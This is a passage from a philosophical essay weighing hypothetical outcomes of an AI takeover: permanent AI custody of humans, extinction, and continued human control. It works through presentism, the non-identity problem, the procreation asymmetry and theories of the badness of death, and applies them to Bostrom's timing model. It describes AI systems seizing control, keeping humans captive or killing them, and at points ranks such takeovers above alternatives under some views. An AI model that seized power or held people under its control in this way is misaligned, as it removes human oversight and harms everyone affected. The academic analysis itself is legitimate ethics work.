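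### Which lifespans to compare

On presentism, the recovered share is the number of years existing people have left in custody divided by the number they would have under human control. Both numbers are 40 in the shared case. The table shows how the share changes when either number changes, assuming the years are of equal quality.

| Years left in custody | Years left under human control | Recovered share |
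|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 40 | 1,400 | 0.029 |
| 700 | 1,400 | 0.5 |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 1 |
| 1,400 | 40 | 35 |

In the second row, custody saves everyone's life and the same 320 billion life-years as before, but those people would have had 11.2 trillion under human control, so custody avoids only 2.9% of the loss. A presentist who accepts these figures should prefer a 3% chance of human control, with extinction otherwise, to guaranteed custody. This is the same as Bostrom's go/no-go choice, except that custody replaces a world without superintelligence, which also gives people 40 years.

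The other thresholds convert in the same way. With a 3% discount rate, the share in the second row rises to 0.56, and with diminishing returns alone it is 0.07. If some existing people could live for a billion years under human control, as Bostrom imagined in 2003, the share for them would be 4 × 10⁻⁸. So presentism places custody far above extinction only if human control would not give people much longer lives than custody would, or if people care much less about distant years than about near ones. However, even 0.029 is almost four trillion times the total view's figure.

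AI systems able to take over the world could presumably work out how to stop ageing. If keeping humans alive takes as few resources as Redwood Research estimates, treating their ageing would not take many more. Systems with some regard for human interests might well do it, but systems that merely refrained from killing people might not. They might also have reasons to keep lifespans short, such as limiting the population without restricting births. If there is a one-in-three chance that custody provides 1,400 years and otherwise it provides 40, the expected share of the 1,400 years is about 0.35.

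In the last row of the table, humans keep control but never develop life extension, perhaps because they permanently ban the AI research that would have produced it. The gain over extinction is then 35 times as large under custody as under human control, so a presentist who cares only about years of life should prefer the takeover. Someone who finds that absurd probably thinks that life under permanent AI control lacks something that a count of years doesn't measure.

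### Saving a few people for longer

The simple model adds up expected years regardless of who gets them. Critics of Bostrom's paper have pointed out that this makes a 97% chance of killing everyone equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and extending the lives of the rest. The second option, which most people would find monstrous, would leave 240 million people with 1,400 years each, or 336 billion life-years, slightly more than the 320 billion that all 8 billion people have now.

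The critics then argue that Bostrom's gamble is even worse, because the 240 million survivors of the monstrous deal could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody alive. They conclude that anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer the deal.

Bostrom replies that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The later models add considerations such as diminishing returns, and he writes that the analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. He also thinks that killing a random 97% of people might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if both had the same expected results. Egalitarians can also object to the inequality of the certain deal, which leaves some people dead and others with enormous lifespans, even if everyone had an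 equal chance beforehand.

The first part of the reply is fair, but the objection still applies to the later models at lower levels of risk. If the best time to launch still carries a 32% risk, the corresponding deal is to kill 32% of people so that the rest can live longer. The distinction between killing and allowing a risk concerns what people may do, and the equality objection concerns how benefits are distributed. A presentist sum includes neither, so a presentist who relies on either has accepted that the sum is incomplete.

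The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of takeover. On the plain sum, a takeover that kills 7.76 billion people and gives the other 240 million 1,400 years each is better than custody that spares everyone for 40 years. Bostrom's curve for diminishing returns reverses this, because it makes 1,400 years worth only about 14 times as much as 40. But even on that curve, the takeover with mass killing is better if it spares more than about 7% of people, or 580 million.

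### Everyone born later

If AI systems sterilised everyone but otherwise left people alone, humanity would die out within about a century. If people have ordinary lifespans, presentism ranks this outcome equal to both a billion years of custody and the human-controlled future, unless people now alive would be worse off for having no children. This form of extinction has a recovered share of 1. Necessitarianism gives the same result whenever extinction is one of the options.

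Greaves uses a starker case against presentism, in which everyone in one future has a blissful life, everyone in another has a hellish one, and none of these people exist yet. Under presentism, the two futures are equally good. A presentist would see no loss if AI systems waited until everyone now alive had died and then tortured everyone born afterwards. As Thornley explains, some person-affecting views avoid this by giving full weight to bad lives among the people they otherwise leave out. Under these views, the good later lives in the shared case still add nothing.

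In his essay *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom's paper for leaving out people's concern for future generations, even when it considers their concern for others. He cares about future generations himself, as many people do. He also expects most people to reject with disbelief the idea of risking everyone's death for a chance to live to 1,000. Such preferences are a reason to doubt that life-years capture what existing people want. Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

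Bostrom has answered complaints about the paper's scope by pointing to its subtitle, which specifies "existing people". He originally planned to analyse the impersonal side as well, but put it off to keep the paper short and says he may never get to it. He stresses that a judgement about the best timing overall would have to include other factors. He also argues that governments and voters typically base their decisions on much narrower interests than those of everyone now alive. This plausibly describes politics, but it gives no reason to ignore later generations. Häggström suspects that readers will take the conclusions as advice, and he has some basis for this, since Bostrom ends the paper with a practical motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

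Past generations could have used the same reasoning. If people with 25 years left to live had been offered a gamble with a 2% chance of 1,400 more years and a 98% chance that everyone would die, accepting would have raised their life expectancy to 28 years, so by this reasoning they should have taken it. If several generations had taken such a gamble, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. A presentist can consistently reply that people alive today would not have counted in those decisions, but few people today are likely to find that persuasive.

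Giving later people full weight is demanding too. Thornley imagines a present generation who are all on course for wonderful lives, but who could make their lives barely worth living to raise the chance that humanity has a future with 10¹⁷ wonderful lives. The total view requires this sacrifice even if it raises that chance by only one in a million. Presentism doesn't require this, but it also implies that giving up a single day each to guarantee all of those future lives would be worse than not doing so.

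## People born under AI control and the non-identity problem

Under presentism and necessitarianism, the 10¹⁶ people born after the takeover do not count in favor of custody. Another person-affecting view might count them, since they are particular people whose lives go well for them. But almost none of them would have existed without the takeover, and it is unclear whether an event can be good or bad for someone who owes their existence to it.

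### Who would have been born otherwise

Each person grows from one egg and one sperm. If a couple conceive even a moment later, a different sperm almost certainly reaches the egg and they have a different child. Large events therefore change who is born almost everywhere. Parfit asked how many people could claim that they would still have been born if nobody had invented railways or cars (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Nonidentity Problem*). In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) adds that these effects spread until two different choices have led to two quite different sets of people, rather than fading like ripples in a pool.

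An AI takeover would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and therefore which people are born. Consider a woman born in custody 200 years after the takeover, with a welfare of 60. People born at that time under human control would have had a welfare of 80, but she would not have been one of them. Her life is worth living and she would not have existed without the takeover, so it has not made her worse off. The same is true of nearly everyone else born in custody. Yet it seems bad to give every later generation worse lives than people could have had. Philosophers call this conflict the non-identity problem. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, Kavka (1982) credits the underlying argument to Robert Adams, Thomas Schwartz and Parfit, who discovered it independently.

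The argument does not cover everyone born after the takeover. A child already in the womb at the time would have existed under human control too, as would a child from a frozen embryo that would have been implanted either way. Each of them is 20 units worse off than they would have been, so they have an ordinary complaint.

Parfit illustrates the problem with three women. Ruth is pregnant, and unless she takes a painless treatment her child will die at 40 instead of 80. Refusing the treatment would clearly be wrong, because it would be much worse for that child. Sarah can only have children who will die at 40, and most people think it is permissible for her to have one, since the child's life would probably be well worth living. Clare will have a child who dies at 40 if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child who lives to 80. Most people think Clare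 ought to wait, although conceiving now would not be worse for the child she would then have.

Parents in custody are in Sarah's position, because any child they have will be unfree. AI systems that could have left humans in control are closer to Clare's position, because if they had, different people would have lived better lives.

### Narrow and wide views

On the narrow view that Parfit describes and rejects, one outcome cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. On this view, the people born in custody add nothing to custody's advantage over extinction, which remains the 320 billion years of life left to people alive at the takeover. Custody is also no worse than the human-controlled future, provided the people alive at the takeover do equally well in both. Later generations' lack of freedom does not make custody worse, because the people in those generations would not have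 existed in the human-controlled future.

A wide view counts being brought into existence as a benefit to a person whose life is good. Each later life in custody then counts as a benefit of 60 units, which makes custody's lead over extinction about 1.9 million times as large. But the recovered share falls sharply, because the 10³⁰ people in the human-controlled future also benefit from existing. If the view simply adds up benefits, the share is 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, the same as on the total view.

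Parfit came to favour a wide principle with two parts. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that an outcome is in one way better if it would "together benefit people more" and in another way better if it would "benefit each person more". He thought a principle of this kind could help to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In the shared case, later lives are worth 60 in custody and 80 under human control, so the second part alone would give a share of about 0.75 if a future without later people counts as zero. Giving the two parts equal weight would make the share about 0.375. But those weights are invented, and the encyclopedia objects that nobody can test such principles until someone explains how to balance their parts.

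David Heyd, who defends a narrow view, denies that anyone can compare a person's life with that person's never existing. A defender of the wide view can reply that a life may be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. But if a benefit need not leave anyone better off than they would have been, adding up benefits looks very much like the total view.

### A child conceived for sale

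Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand him over at birth as a slave to a wealthy man, for $50,000. *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells the case with the couple wanting the money for a yacht. The master turns out to be reasonably enlightened, and the child grows up to have a life he considers worth living. If the couple had refused the contract and still had a child, it would almost certainly have been a different child, so on a narrow person-affecting view they have done nothing wrong. Kavka called their conduct "outrageous", and most people would agree.

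The slave's case closely resembles custody, in which people also have lives worth living but are under someone else's control. One difference is that custody is permanent by definition, whereas the free people around a slave might one day release him.

The non-identity argument is a defense for the couple, whose decision led to the child's existence, but not for the master, who could free the boy on any day and leave him better off. AI systems would be in both positions. Their takeover led to the woman's existence, but keeping her unfree when she is 30 does not. If releasing her would improve the rest of her life, she has the same complaint as any unjustly held prisoner. On a narrow view, the way the systems treat people after birth can therefore be wrong, but this is not a basis for ranking custody below the human-controlled future, in which she never exists.

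An AI system might also choose exactly whom to create, perhaps by growing stored embryos. Some of Heyd's remarks suggest that people who do not yet exist have no moral status for an agent who controls whether they will exist, even if that agent could give the same child a better life. The system would then owe the future child nothing when it decided to raise them in captivity. David Boonin also thinks the couple in Kavka's case do no wrong, but he excuses creating a flawed life only if that life could not exist without its flaws. On his view, the system would have no excuse if it could have raised the same embryo in freedom.

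Boonin attributes the widespread reaction to the slave child to a confusion. He argues that when someone has a poor life, somebody has usually been made worse off, and people forget that these cases are exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that philosophers since Parfit have kept in mind that a poor life doesn't always mean someone has been made worse off, and still think such choices are wrong.

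### Explaining what is wrong with it

Impersonal principles give the most direct explanation. Parfit once proposed that if the same number of people will exist either way, it is worse if those who exist have a lower quality of life. On this principle, it is worse for an AI system to breed ten billion captives than to create ten billion freer people instead. The principle does not rank custody against the human-controlled future, because their populations differ in size. A principle that compares populations of different sizes has to answer the objections to the total, average and critical-level views. Other philosophers hold what Parfit calls a two-tier view, on which there is a reason to avoid creating the poorer lives, but a weaker one than if the same people would exist either way and be worse off.

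Rights might explain the wrong without any comparison of welfare. In James Woodward's example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but it still violates his rights. A child may likewise have a right not to be born a slave, even if the child could not have had a better life. Parfit objected that a person who is glad to be alive might waive such a right, much as doctors assume that an unconscious patient would consent to urgent heart surgery.

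Rights-based accounts also have trouble with the case of an enslaved couple who cannot escape. If every child has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple would act wrongly by having a child, and that verdict seems harsh. Humans whom an AI allows to reproduce would be in the same position. Hallie Liberto's account avoids this problem because it treats unfair exploitation as the wrong, and the enslaved parents do not exploit their child. On this account, an AI that bred humans for experiments or entertainment would wrong them, but an AI that merely tolerated human families, giving up little to do so, might not be exploiting anybody.

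Parfit argues more generally against solutions based on how an act treats the child. Clare treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does nothing wrong, so the treatment cannot be what makes Clare's act wrong. This argument is convincing for an inherited disease, but less so for Kavka's couple, who hand their child to a slaveholder, or for AI systems that create people to control them.

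On another group of accounts, an act can harm someone without making them worse off overall. In Seana Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits the recipient on the head. The recipient has been harmed, though the gold more than compensates for the injury. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms them even if they could not have existed without it. But her list does not include lack of political control, and people with a welfare of 60 may well suffer fewer of the listed harms than people do today. Bonnie Steinbock's "decent minimum" requires a reasonable prospect of things like pleasure, learning and relationships, which comfortable captives would have. Custody is therefore objectionable on these accounts only if Harman's list is extended to include unfreedom or Steinbock's minimum is set high enough to require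 self-rule.

Caspar Hare suggests assessing harm to whoever fits a description, instead of harm to particular individuals. "The couple's child" is a slave if they sign the contract and free if they do not, so the contract is worse for "the couple's child", although the phrase refers to different people in the two cases. Philosophers call this *de dicto* harm. In the same sense, a takeover is worse for "the next generation", whose welfare falls from 80 to 60, and breeding captives is worse for "the humans this system creates" than creating free humans would be. But if humans went extinct, nobody would fit the description, so the proposal does not strengthen the case for preferring custody to extinction. Parfit doubted that any familiar moral principle lets us conclude from a claim about a description that the couple acted wrongly.

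Melinda Roberts offers a further reply, based on probability. Before the couple sign the contract, any given possible child has a tiny chance of existing whether they sign or not. Roberts argues that these chances cancel out, so the actual child had better prospects if the couple refused and had a child anyway. In the shared case, the chances would not be equal. A hundred trillion times as many people would be born under human control, so a given possible person would presumably be more likely to exist there than in custody. But counting that extra chance of existing as a gain comes close to the total view again.

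### Conditional reasons

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence, and that philosophers have gone wrong by treating well-being as something to promote. His dissertation, *'Making people happy, not making happy people'* (Frick 2014), draws a parallel with promises. Someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to increase the number of kept promises.

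Frick's condition is that if a person exists, that person's life should go well. An AI system satisfies it by creating nobody or by creating people who live well, and violates it by creating miserable people. The condition therefore gives the system no reason to create happy people for their own sake. If the system is going to create people anyway, Frick's account is meant to give it a reason to prefer those who would live better. The same reason applies when the system lets people have children, since it can affect how those children live.

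*Against Conditional Beneficence* reports that many regard Frick's account as the best existing defence of the view that we have reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. The post itself argues that Frick confuses two distinctions when he contrasts reasons concerning states with reasons concerning individuals. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find the account more plausible than earlier ones but also criticise it. The account is easier to apply to one person than to two. If the reason is for the sake of the woman at 60, creating someone else at 80 does nothing for her, and the account needs a further step to explain why the system should have done so.

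### Miserable lives and happy ones

Frick is defending what philosophers call the asymmetry. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) states it as a rule for choosing between creating nobody and creating some people, when the choice affects no one else. We ought not to create people who would certainly have bad lives, and we may but need not create people who would certainly have good ones. The usual motivation is that a miserable person has a complaint about being created, whereas someone who would have been happy but never exists has no complaint.

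Custodial lives in the shared case are all worth living, but over a billion years illness or bad luck would surely make some people miserable. On one simple theory based on the asymmetry, we should choose the option with the least total harm. The table assumes that a miserable life has a welfare of −10 and that ten million people are born each year.

| Proportion of later lives that are miserable | Welfare subtracted over a billion years | When this outweighs the survivors' 3.2 × 10¹¹ |
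|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | never |
| One in a million | 10¹¹ | not within a billion years |
| One in 100,000 | 10¹² | after 320 million years |
| One in 1,000 | 10¹⁴ | after 3.2 million years |
| One in 100 | 10¹⁵ | after 320,000 years |

On the harm-minimising theory, each miserable life reduces custody's lead over extinction, and no number of happy lives restores it. If one life in a million is also miserable in the human-controlled future, that future contains 10²⁴ miserable lives and ranks below extinction, while custody still ranks above extinction. Thomas treats this tendency to favour extinction as a defect of the theory, which seems right.

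His remedy is to let good lives offset bad ones. In his example, an act creates two people at 10 and one at −1. The good lives can justify the act without making it obligatory. Pummer similarly says in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* that happiness in new lives gives a permitting reason and suffering gives a requiring one. With offsetting, custody's lead stays at 3.2 × 10¹¹ as long as later lives are good on average. Later generations can reduce the lead but cannot increase it.

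### The asymmetry under uncertainty

No parent can be certain that a child's life will be good. Thomas considers a person who will have a welfare of 100 if a coin lands heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge, which is extremely unlikely. A rule of minimising expected harm forbids creating her, because not creating her carries no risk of harm. He proposes instead that creating people whose lives are good in expectation is permitted but not required. Suppose each child born under AI control has a 99% chance of a life at 60 and a 1% chance that the AI turns cruel and the child has a life at −1,000. The expected welfare is 49.4, so Thomas's proposal permits captive parents to have children.

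He supports this with principles that link risky choices to risk-free ones. Roughly, two choices should be judged alike if every individual faces the same prospects in both, or if in each possible state the same numbers of people gain and lose the same amounts. Together with a principle about scaling populations up, these imply that a theory's judgments in risk-free cases determine its judgments in risky ones. A 1% risk of misery for every child must then be judged the same way as certain misery for 1% of them.

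Thomas leaves open whether creating good lives can justify a loss to people who exist anyway. Suppose people in custody could each live one more year by having no children. On a "hard" view they ought to remain childless, while on a "soft" view they may have children anyway. Thomas also leaves open whether it matters that different people would exist. He calls a view "wide" if it treats replacing people with the same number of better-off people like improving the original people's lives. Unlike the wide view described earlier, a view that is wide in this sense adds no value for extra happy people.

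In the shared case, his wide formulas give the reasons to choose custody over extinction a strength of 3.2 × 10¹¹. The reasons to choose human control over extinction have the same strength, because only the people already alive count in both comparisons. But the reasons to choose human control over custody have a strength of 2 × 10¹⁷, because 10¹⁶ people could have been replaced by people with 20 more units each. The strengths for the steps from extinction to custody and from custody to human control do not add up to the strength for going directly from extinction to human control. The recovered share therefore has no stable meaning, and anyone who holds such a view has to compare the outcomes in pairs.

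Thomas applies his theories to a choice about the long-term future. The current path probably leads to a great future with 10²⁰ flourishing lives, but there are equal small chances of extinction and of a drab future. The drab future has just as many lives, but they are barely worth living on average, and some are bad. By making the same sacrifice, present people could replace either extinction or the drab future with a great one. All four versions of the view (wide or narrow, hard or soft) permit replacing the drab future and rule out doing nothing. None requires replacing extinction, and the hard versions do not permit it when all three options are available. In a talk on the paper, Thomas concludes that a great many views would support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

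Custody resembles the drab future, which suggests that people who accept the asymmetry may have more reason to prevent a bad custody than to prevent extinction. Two points weaken this conclusion. The narrow views reject the drab future because of the bad lives in it, so they have no such objection to a custody in which every later life is good. An AI that caused extinction would also kill 8 billion existing people, a loss that all four views count in full, whereas Thomas's extinct future only lacks later people.

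## How bad dying in a takeover is for the person who dies

On person-affecting views, custody is better than extinction mainly because the 8 billion people alive at the takeover survive. Counting that benefit as 320 billion years of life assumes that losing a year is equally bad for everyone, regardless of their age or how far in the future the year is. Philosophers disagree about this, and some have denied that death harms the person who dies.

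### What death takes away

On the deprivation account, death is bad for people because it takes away good life that they would otherwise have had. Garcia and Braun list Thomas Nagel, Fred Feldman, Ben Bradley and Jeff McMahan among its defenders. Bradley's version, which Millum (2015) quotes in *Age and Death*, covers any event in a person's life:

value of an event for a person = value of her actual life − value of the life she would have had without the event

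If each good year of life counts as one unit, and a 30-year-old woman dies when she would otherwise have had 50 more good years, her death has a value of −50 for her. A death that spares someone years of agony can have a positive value for that person.

How bad it is to die in a takeover depends on what would have happened otherwise. The average victim loses 40 years of life compared with custody, but 1,400 compared with human control if medicine had stopped ageing. The first loss is 2.9% of the second, and this percentage is the presentist's recovered share.

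In *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), McMahan proposes that we judge how much a person lost by dying by imagining away the whole chain of causes that led to the death, rather than only the immediate cause. In his example, a soldier shoots a young cavalry officer whom another soldier would have shot a few seconds later. If we imagine away only the first soldier's bullet, the officer lost a few seconds of life and his death was hardly a misfortune, which McMahan finds unacceptable. The whole chain of causes includes the war, so under McMahan's rule the officer lost decades.

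The rule gives a different result for Joe, who is killed by a bus at 29. An autopsy shows that a hidden disease would have killed him within two months. The disease played no part in the accident, so he would still have had it without the accident, which therefore took at most two months of life from him. His mother still has reason to grieve, because the bus and the disease together deprived him of a future.

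Victims of extinction are more like the officer. AI systems trying to kill everyone would presumably have several ways to kill each person, so a victim might have lived only minutes longer if one weapon had failed. Under McMahan's rule, we instead imagine that the whole takeover never happened, so the loss is the life the victim would have had under human control. He adds that narrower comparisons are right for decisions made when it is too late to prevent the whole chain of causes. A doctor who can prevent a haemorrhage in a patient dying of cancer should consider only the days the patient would live before the cancer killed him. Likewise, someone who can no longer stop a takeover but might get the systems to spare people should compare death with life in the systems' custody.

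Missing the chance to live for 1,400 years could be a loss even though few people today expect to live that long. McMahan thinks that someone who badly wants to visit distant parts of the universe suffers a misfortune in being unable to go, but doesn't deserve pity, because pity depends on what people can reasonably expect from life. By the same reasoning, dying at 80 in custody could be a serious loss even if nobody at the time thought of it as one.

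### The Epicurean argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death does not harm us, because while we exist we are not dead, and once we are dead there is nobody left to harm. His argument depends on the claim that people can suffer a misfortune only if they exist when it occurs, which McMahan calls the existence requirement. If Epicurus is right, a sudden and painless extinction harms nobody. On a narrow person-affecting view, neither custody nor the human-controlled future is then better than extinction, and the recovered share is undefined.

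The standard reply is that death harms people by giving them the worse of two possible lives, which does not require them to exist afterwards. McMahan also attacks the existence requirement directly. He imagines a man on holiday on a remote island whose life's work collapses on a Friday. The news will not reach the island until Monday, and a shark kills him on Sunday. If the collapse was a misfortune for him even though he never heard of it, it is hard to believe that it would not have been one if it had happened on Monday, after his death. In McMahan's view, people must exist to suffer things like toothache, but it is a mistake to extend this requirement to death, the one case where what people object to is ceasing to exist. An Epicurean can still answer that only experienced misfortunes count, so the collapse on Friday was no misfortune either. But this implies that a man whose friends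 secretly despise him suffers no misfortune if he never experiences any effect of it, which few people would accept.

McMahan also argues that even if Epicurus is right that dying is not bad for people, continuing to live can be good for them. He compares this to coming into existence, which he, like defenders of the wide view, thinks can be good for a person. Custody would then be better than extinction because 8 billion people would continue to live, which is good for them.

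That comparison is a problem for a presentist because it makes later lives seem to count too, which leads back to the wide view's tiny share. A presentist does better to reject the Epicurean argument outright. As McMahan points out, death, unlike never existing, always happens to an actual person.

### Ties to one's later self

McMahan developed a version of the deprivation account that gives less weight to some of the lost years. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* bases it on Parfit's thought experiment in which a surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into the bodies of his identical brothers. Two people wake up, each with the man's memories and character. He cannot be both of them, yet Parfit thinks he keeps most of what matters to him in survival. So the psychological ties between the earlier person and the later ones are what matter, such as memories, beliefs,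 desires and character traits.

These ties come in degrees, unlike identity, and they usually weaken with time. On McMahan's time-relative interest account, the strength of someone's interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and how strong their ties are to the later self who would enjoy it. A death is then as bad as the sum of the good in the lost years, with each year's good multiplied by the strength of the person's ties to their later self in that year.

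The table applies this to three people whom AI systems kill but could have kept in custody. The figures are invented, and each weight is an average over the years lost.

| Person killed | Good years lost | Connection weight | Weighted years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 75 | 0.05 | 3.75 |
| 30-year-old | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| 80-year-old | 8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

On the plain deprivation account, the newborn's death is the worst and the 80-year-old's the least bad. On McMahan's account, the 30-year-old's death is the worst, followed by the 80-year-old's and then the newborn's. The newborn's death would be worse than the 80-year-old's if its weight were above about 0.1, and worse than the 30-year-old's only if it were above 0.4.

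Millum writes that, on accounts of this kind, the badness of death rises as a child's mind develops, peaks, and then declines as fewer years remain. He thinks that most of what matters is already present at five, when children typically have lasting memories, understand past and future, and form close friendships. Fewer than one person in ten is under five, so the discount for early childhood has a fairly small effect on the total loss from extinction, whereas a discount for years in the distant future affects everyone.

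### Very long lives

Suppose the strength of a person's connection to the self they will be in t years is

e^(−t/50)

It falls to 45% after 40 years and to about 2% after 200. Adding up the weights over a remaining life of T good years gives

50 × (1 − e^(−T/50))

Forty years then count as about 27.5 weighted years, and 1,400 years as about 50. Custody without life extension therefore avoids about 55% of the loss, compared with 2.9% when every year counts equally. A presentist who accepts these weights should prefer guaranteed custody to a 50% chance of human control and a 50% chance of extinction.

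The 50-year scale is a stipulation, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Decay scale in years | 40 years, weighted | 1,400 years, weighted | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 17.3 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 27.5 | 50 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 33.0 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 200 | 36.3 | 200 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 39.2 | 753 | 0.052 |
| No decay | 40 | 1,400 | 0.029 |

The table treats 40 and 1,400 years as fixed spans. In Bostrom's model they are averages, because people die at a constant yearly rate. Using that constant rate instead of fixed spans lowers the share on the 50-year scale from 0.55 to 0.46.

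A decay scale of 50 years has the same effect as discounting future welfare by 2% a year. Bostrom's 3% rate corresponds to a scale of about 33 years. He treats the discount as a pure time preference, caring less about something just because it happens later. McMahan's account gives a reason for caring less, and it implies that the discount should be steeper for people who change quickly. There is some evidence that people think this way. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* reports that participants who saw a stronger connection between two parts of their lives discounted later benefits less, including money and good days at work. That does not show that they were right to discount, and people's answers about ordinary lifetimes may be a poor guide to how they would feel about themselves 500 years from now.

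The curve may also fall too far. McMahan's 1988 paper argues that indirect ties matter too. I may have no direct ties to myself in 300 years, but I care about myself in 50 years, and that self will care about a later one. If the connection never fell below 5% (with the other 95% decaying as before), 40 years would be worth about 28 weighted years and 1,400 years about 118. The value of 40 years as a share of the value of 1,400 would fall to 0.24. McMahan adds that personal change need not weaken the ties if it fulfils earlier plans, so they might decay much more slowly in a life organised around projects lasting centuries.

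Another part of his theory would instead raise the share. He gives less weight to goods that the victim never cared about while alive, and much of what people might enjoy a thousand years from now is probably of this kind.

In *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, Glannon (2002) argues that a life much longer than today's norm would be undesirable. As Harris (2002) summarises his reasoning in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, extending biological life would not extend psychological life to match, and could eventually end a person's identity. The decay example does not support a conclusion this strong, since an extra good year with a small positive weight still adds some value. Mosakas (2025) uses the deprivation account to argue that life extension is desirable.

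### Infants and changing interests

McMahan discounts the deaths of infants and fetuses mainly because the plain deprivation account, without the discount, implies that the worst possible death comes immediately after a person begins to exist. Many people think that a person begins to exist at conception, and McMahan estimates that at least two in three human embryos die naturally before birth. If each of those deaths were worse than a young adult's, they would be a vast continuing tragedy, yet societies spend little on preventing them.

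In *The Worst Time to Die* (2008), Bradley argues that death is typically worse the earlier it comes. He suggests that a fetus might lose more than an adult by dying, but that its loss matters less morally because it has a lower moral status. Millum doubts this, since people usually judge how much a harm matters by how bad it is for the victim. Low spending on early miscarriages is fairly weak evidence, however, because people may neglect them through ignorance or habit.

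A case about a sick newborn is harder for McMahan. Without treatment the baby will die at one month, while the treatment makes death at 35 inevitable. Most people think the baby should have the treatment, although on his account death at 35 is worse than death at one month. He answers that how bad a death is for the person at the time is a separate question from how good the whole life is, so the treatment can be better for the baby even though it leads to a worse death.

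The philosopher John Broome objects that relying on interests that change over time leads to conflicting decisions. In a case Millum discusses, a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in 30 years, and a doctor can treat only one of them. The adult has the stronger interest now, but the former newborn will have the stronger interest in 30 years, so the doctor would then have reason to reverse the decision. Millum replies that we should measure the interest at the time of death, which favours treating the newborn. The same rule gives a sensible result for a takeover 30 years away, because today's newborns will be 30 by then and have as much to lose as any other 30-year-old.

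But measuring the loss at the time of death gives an implausible result when custody lacks life extension. Suppose a woman dies of old age 40 years after the takeover, under AI systems that could have stopped her ageing. She loses 1,360 years that she would have had under human control, which are worth about 50 weighted years to her at that point. If she had died in the takeover, she would have lost 1,400 years, also worth about 50. By this measure the two deaths are equally bad, although she is clearly better off with the extra 40 years.

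The 55% figure therefore depends on looking ahead from the moment of the takeover. The share is still 2.9% when measured by the value of whole lives. McMahan says in *Early Death and Later Suffering* that his account concerns the strength of people's interests at particular times, not how much worse a death makes the outcome. Broome thinks that a theory of the badness of death should follow from a theory of good lives. Broome's approach seems better for ranking outcomes, and the 55% figure is better understood as a guide to how much reason people alive at the takeover have to care.

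Another objection, from Tim Campbell, concerns two newborns, Alex and Ben. In outcome X, Alex dies at birth and Ben lives to 80. In Y, Alex lives to 30 and Ben to 80. In Z, Alex lives to 70 and Ben dies at birth. Y seems better than X, because Alex gains 30 years. Z seems better than Y if 40 more years matter more to a 30-year-old than 80 years do to a newborn. But X seems better than Z, because the surviving newborn lives 80 years rather than 70. McMahan accepts this circular ranking in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, explaining that Alex's 30 years are a gain compared with dying at birth but a loss compared with living to 70. No recovered share can be calculated from a circular ranking. The problem does not arise for adults alive at the takeover if we judge all three outcomes by their interests at that moment.

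Suffering complicates the account. Suppose the only way to save a fetus will cause it months of intense pain many years later, with little happiness in between. On the basic account the fetus has almost no interest in avoiding that pain, yet McMahan thinks it would be wrong to save it. He considers an asymmetric version in which weak ties reduce the reason to provide later benefits but not the reason to prevent later suffering. In a very long life in custody, on the 50-year scale, a good year 200 years after the takeover would count for 2% of its full value, while a year of torment then would count in full. McMahan softens this asymmetry by letting good experiences compensate for suffering in the same life, even when they give no reason to prolong it.

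### Everyone dying at once

Whether extinction is worse for its victims than 8 billion separate deaths depends partly on how we add up the losses. If we imagine for each victim that she alone had survived, she might have lived five lonely years. Across 8 billion victims, that totals 40 billion years, an eighth of the 320 billion that people would have had together in custody. McMahan's rule avoids this mistake because it requires us to imagine that the whole takeover never happened, so everyone else survives too.

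Dying together causes less harm in one respect, because nobody is left to grieve and no parents outlive their children. A takeover that killed 4 billion people would leave the other 4 billion to grieve. Hardly anyone would regard that grief as a reason to kill the survivors, since each of them would lose decades of life.

Dying along with everyone else may also make each death worse. McMahan holds that death is worse when it makes a person's earlier efforts pointless, and he quotes Michael Lockwood's comparison of such efforts to "roads that lead nowhere". When one scientist dies, colleagues can finish her work, and when a father dies, someone else can raise his children. If everybody dies, no one can do either, so each victim loses their remaining years and also the point of much of what they did. The same reasoning applies to people who died long before the takeover, if they had worked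 for something they hoped would last.

Whether this harms the victims depends on what can be good or bad for a person. Hedonists would deny that it does, because they think only experiences matter and the dead never learn that their work came to nothing. McMahan thinks that anyone who rejects both Epicurus and hedonism will probably have to accept that events after people's deaths can harm them. If the added harm were equivalent to ten weighted years for each person and custody avoided it entirely, the share on the 50-year scale would rise from 0.55 to about 0.63. Custody would avoid less of this harm for people whose efforts depended on humans keeping control of their future.

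## What existing people want besides staying alive

The calculations for people alive at the takeover have so far counted years of life, with some adjustments for quality and distance in time. On that measure, forty comfortable years under permanent AI control are as good as forty equally comfortable years of freedom. But people also want other things, some of them more than their own survival. Parents risk their lives for their children, and soldiers have died fighting for their countries' independence.

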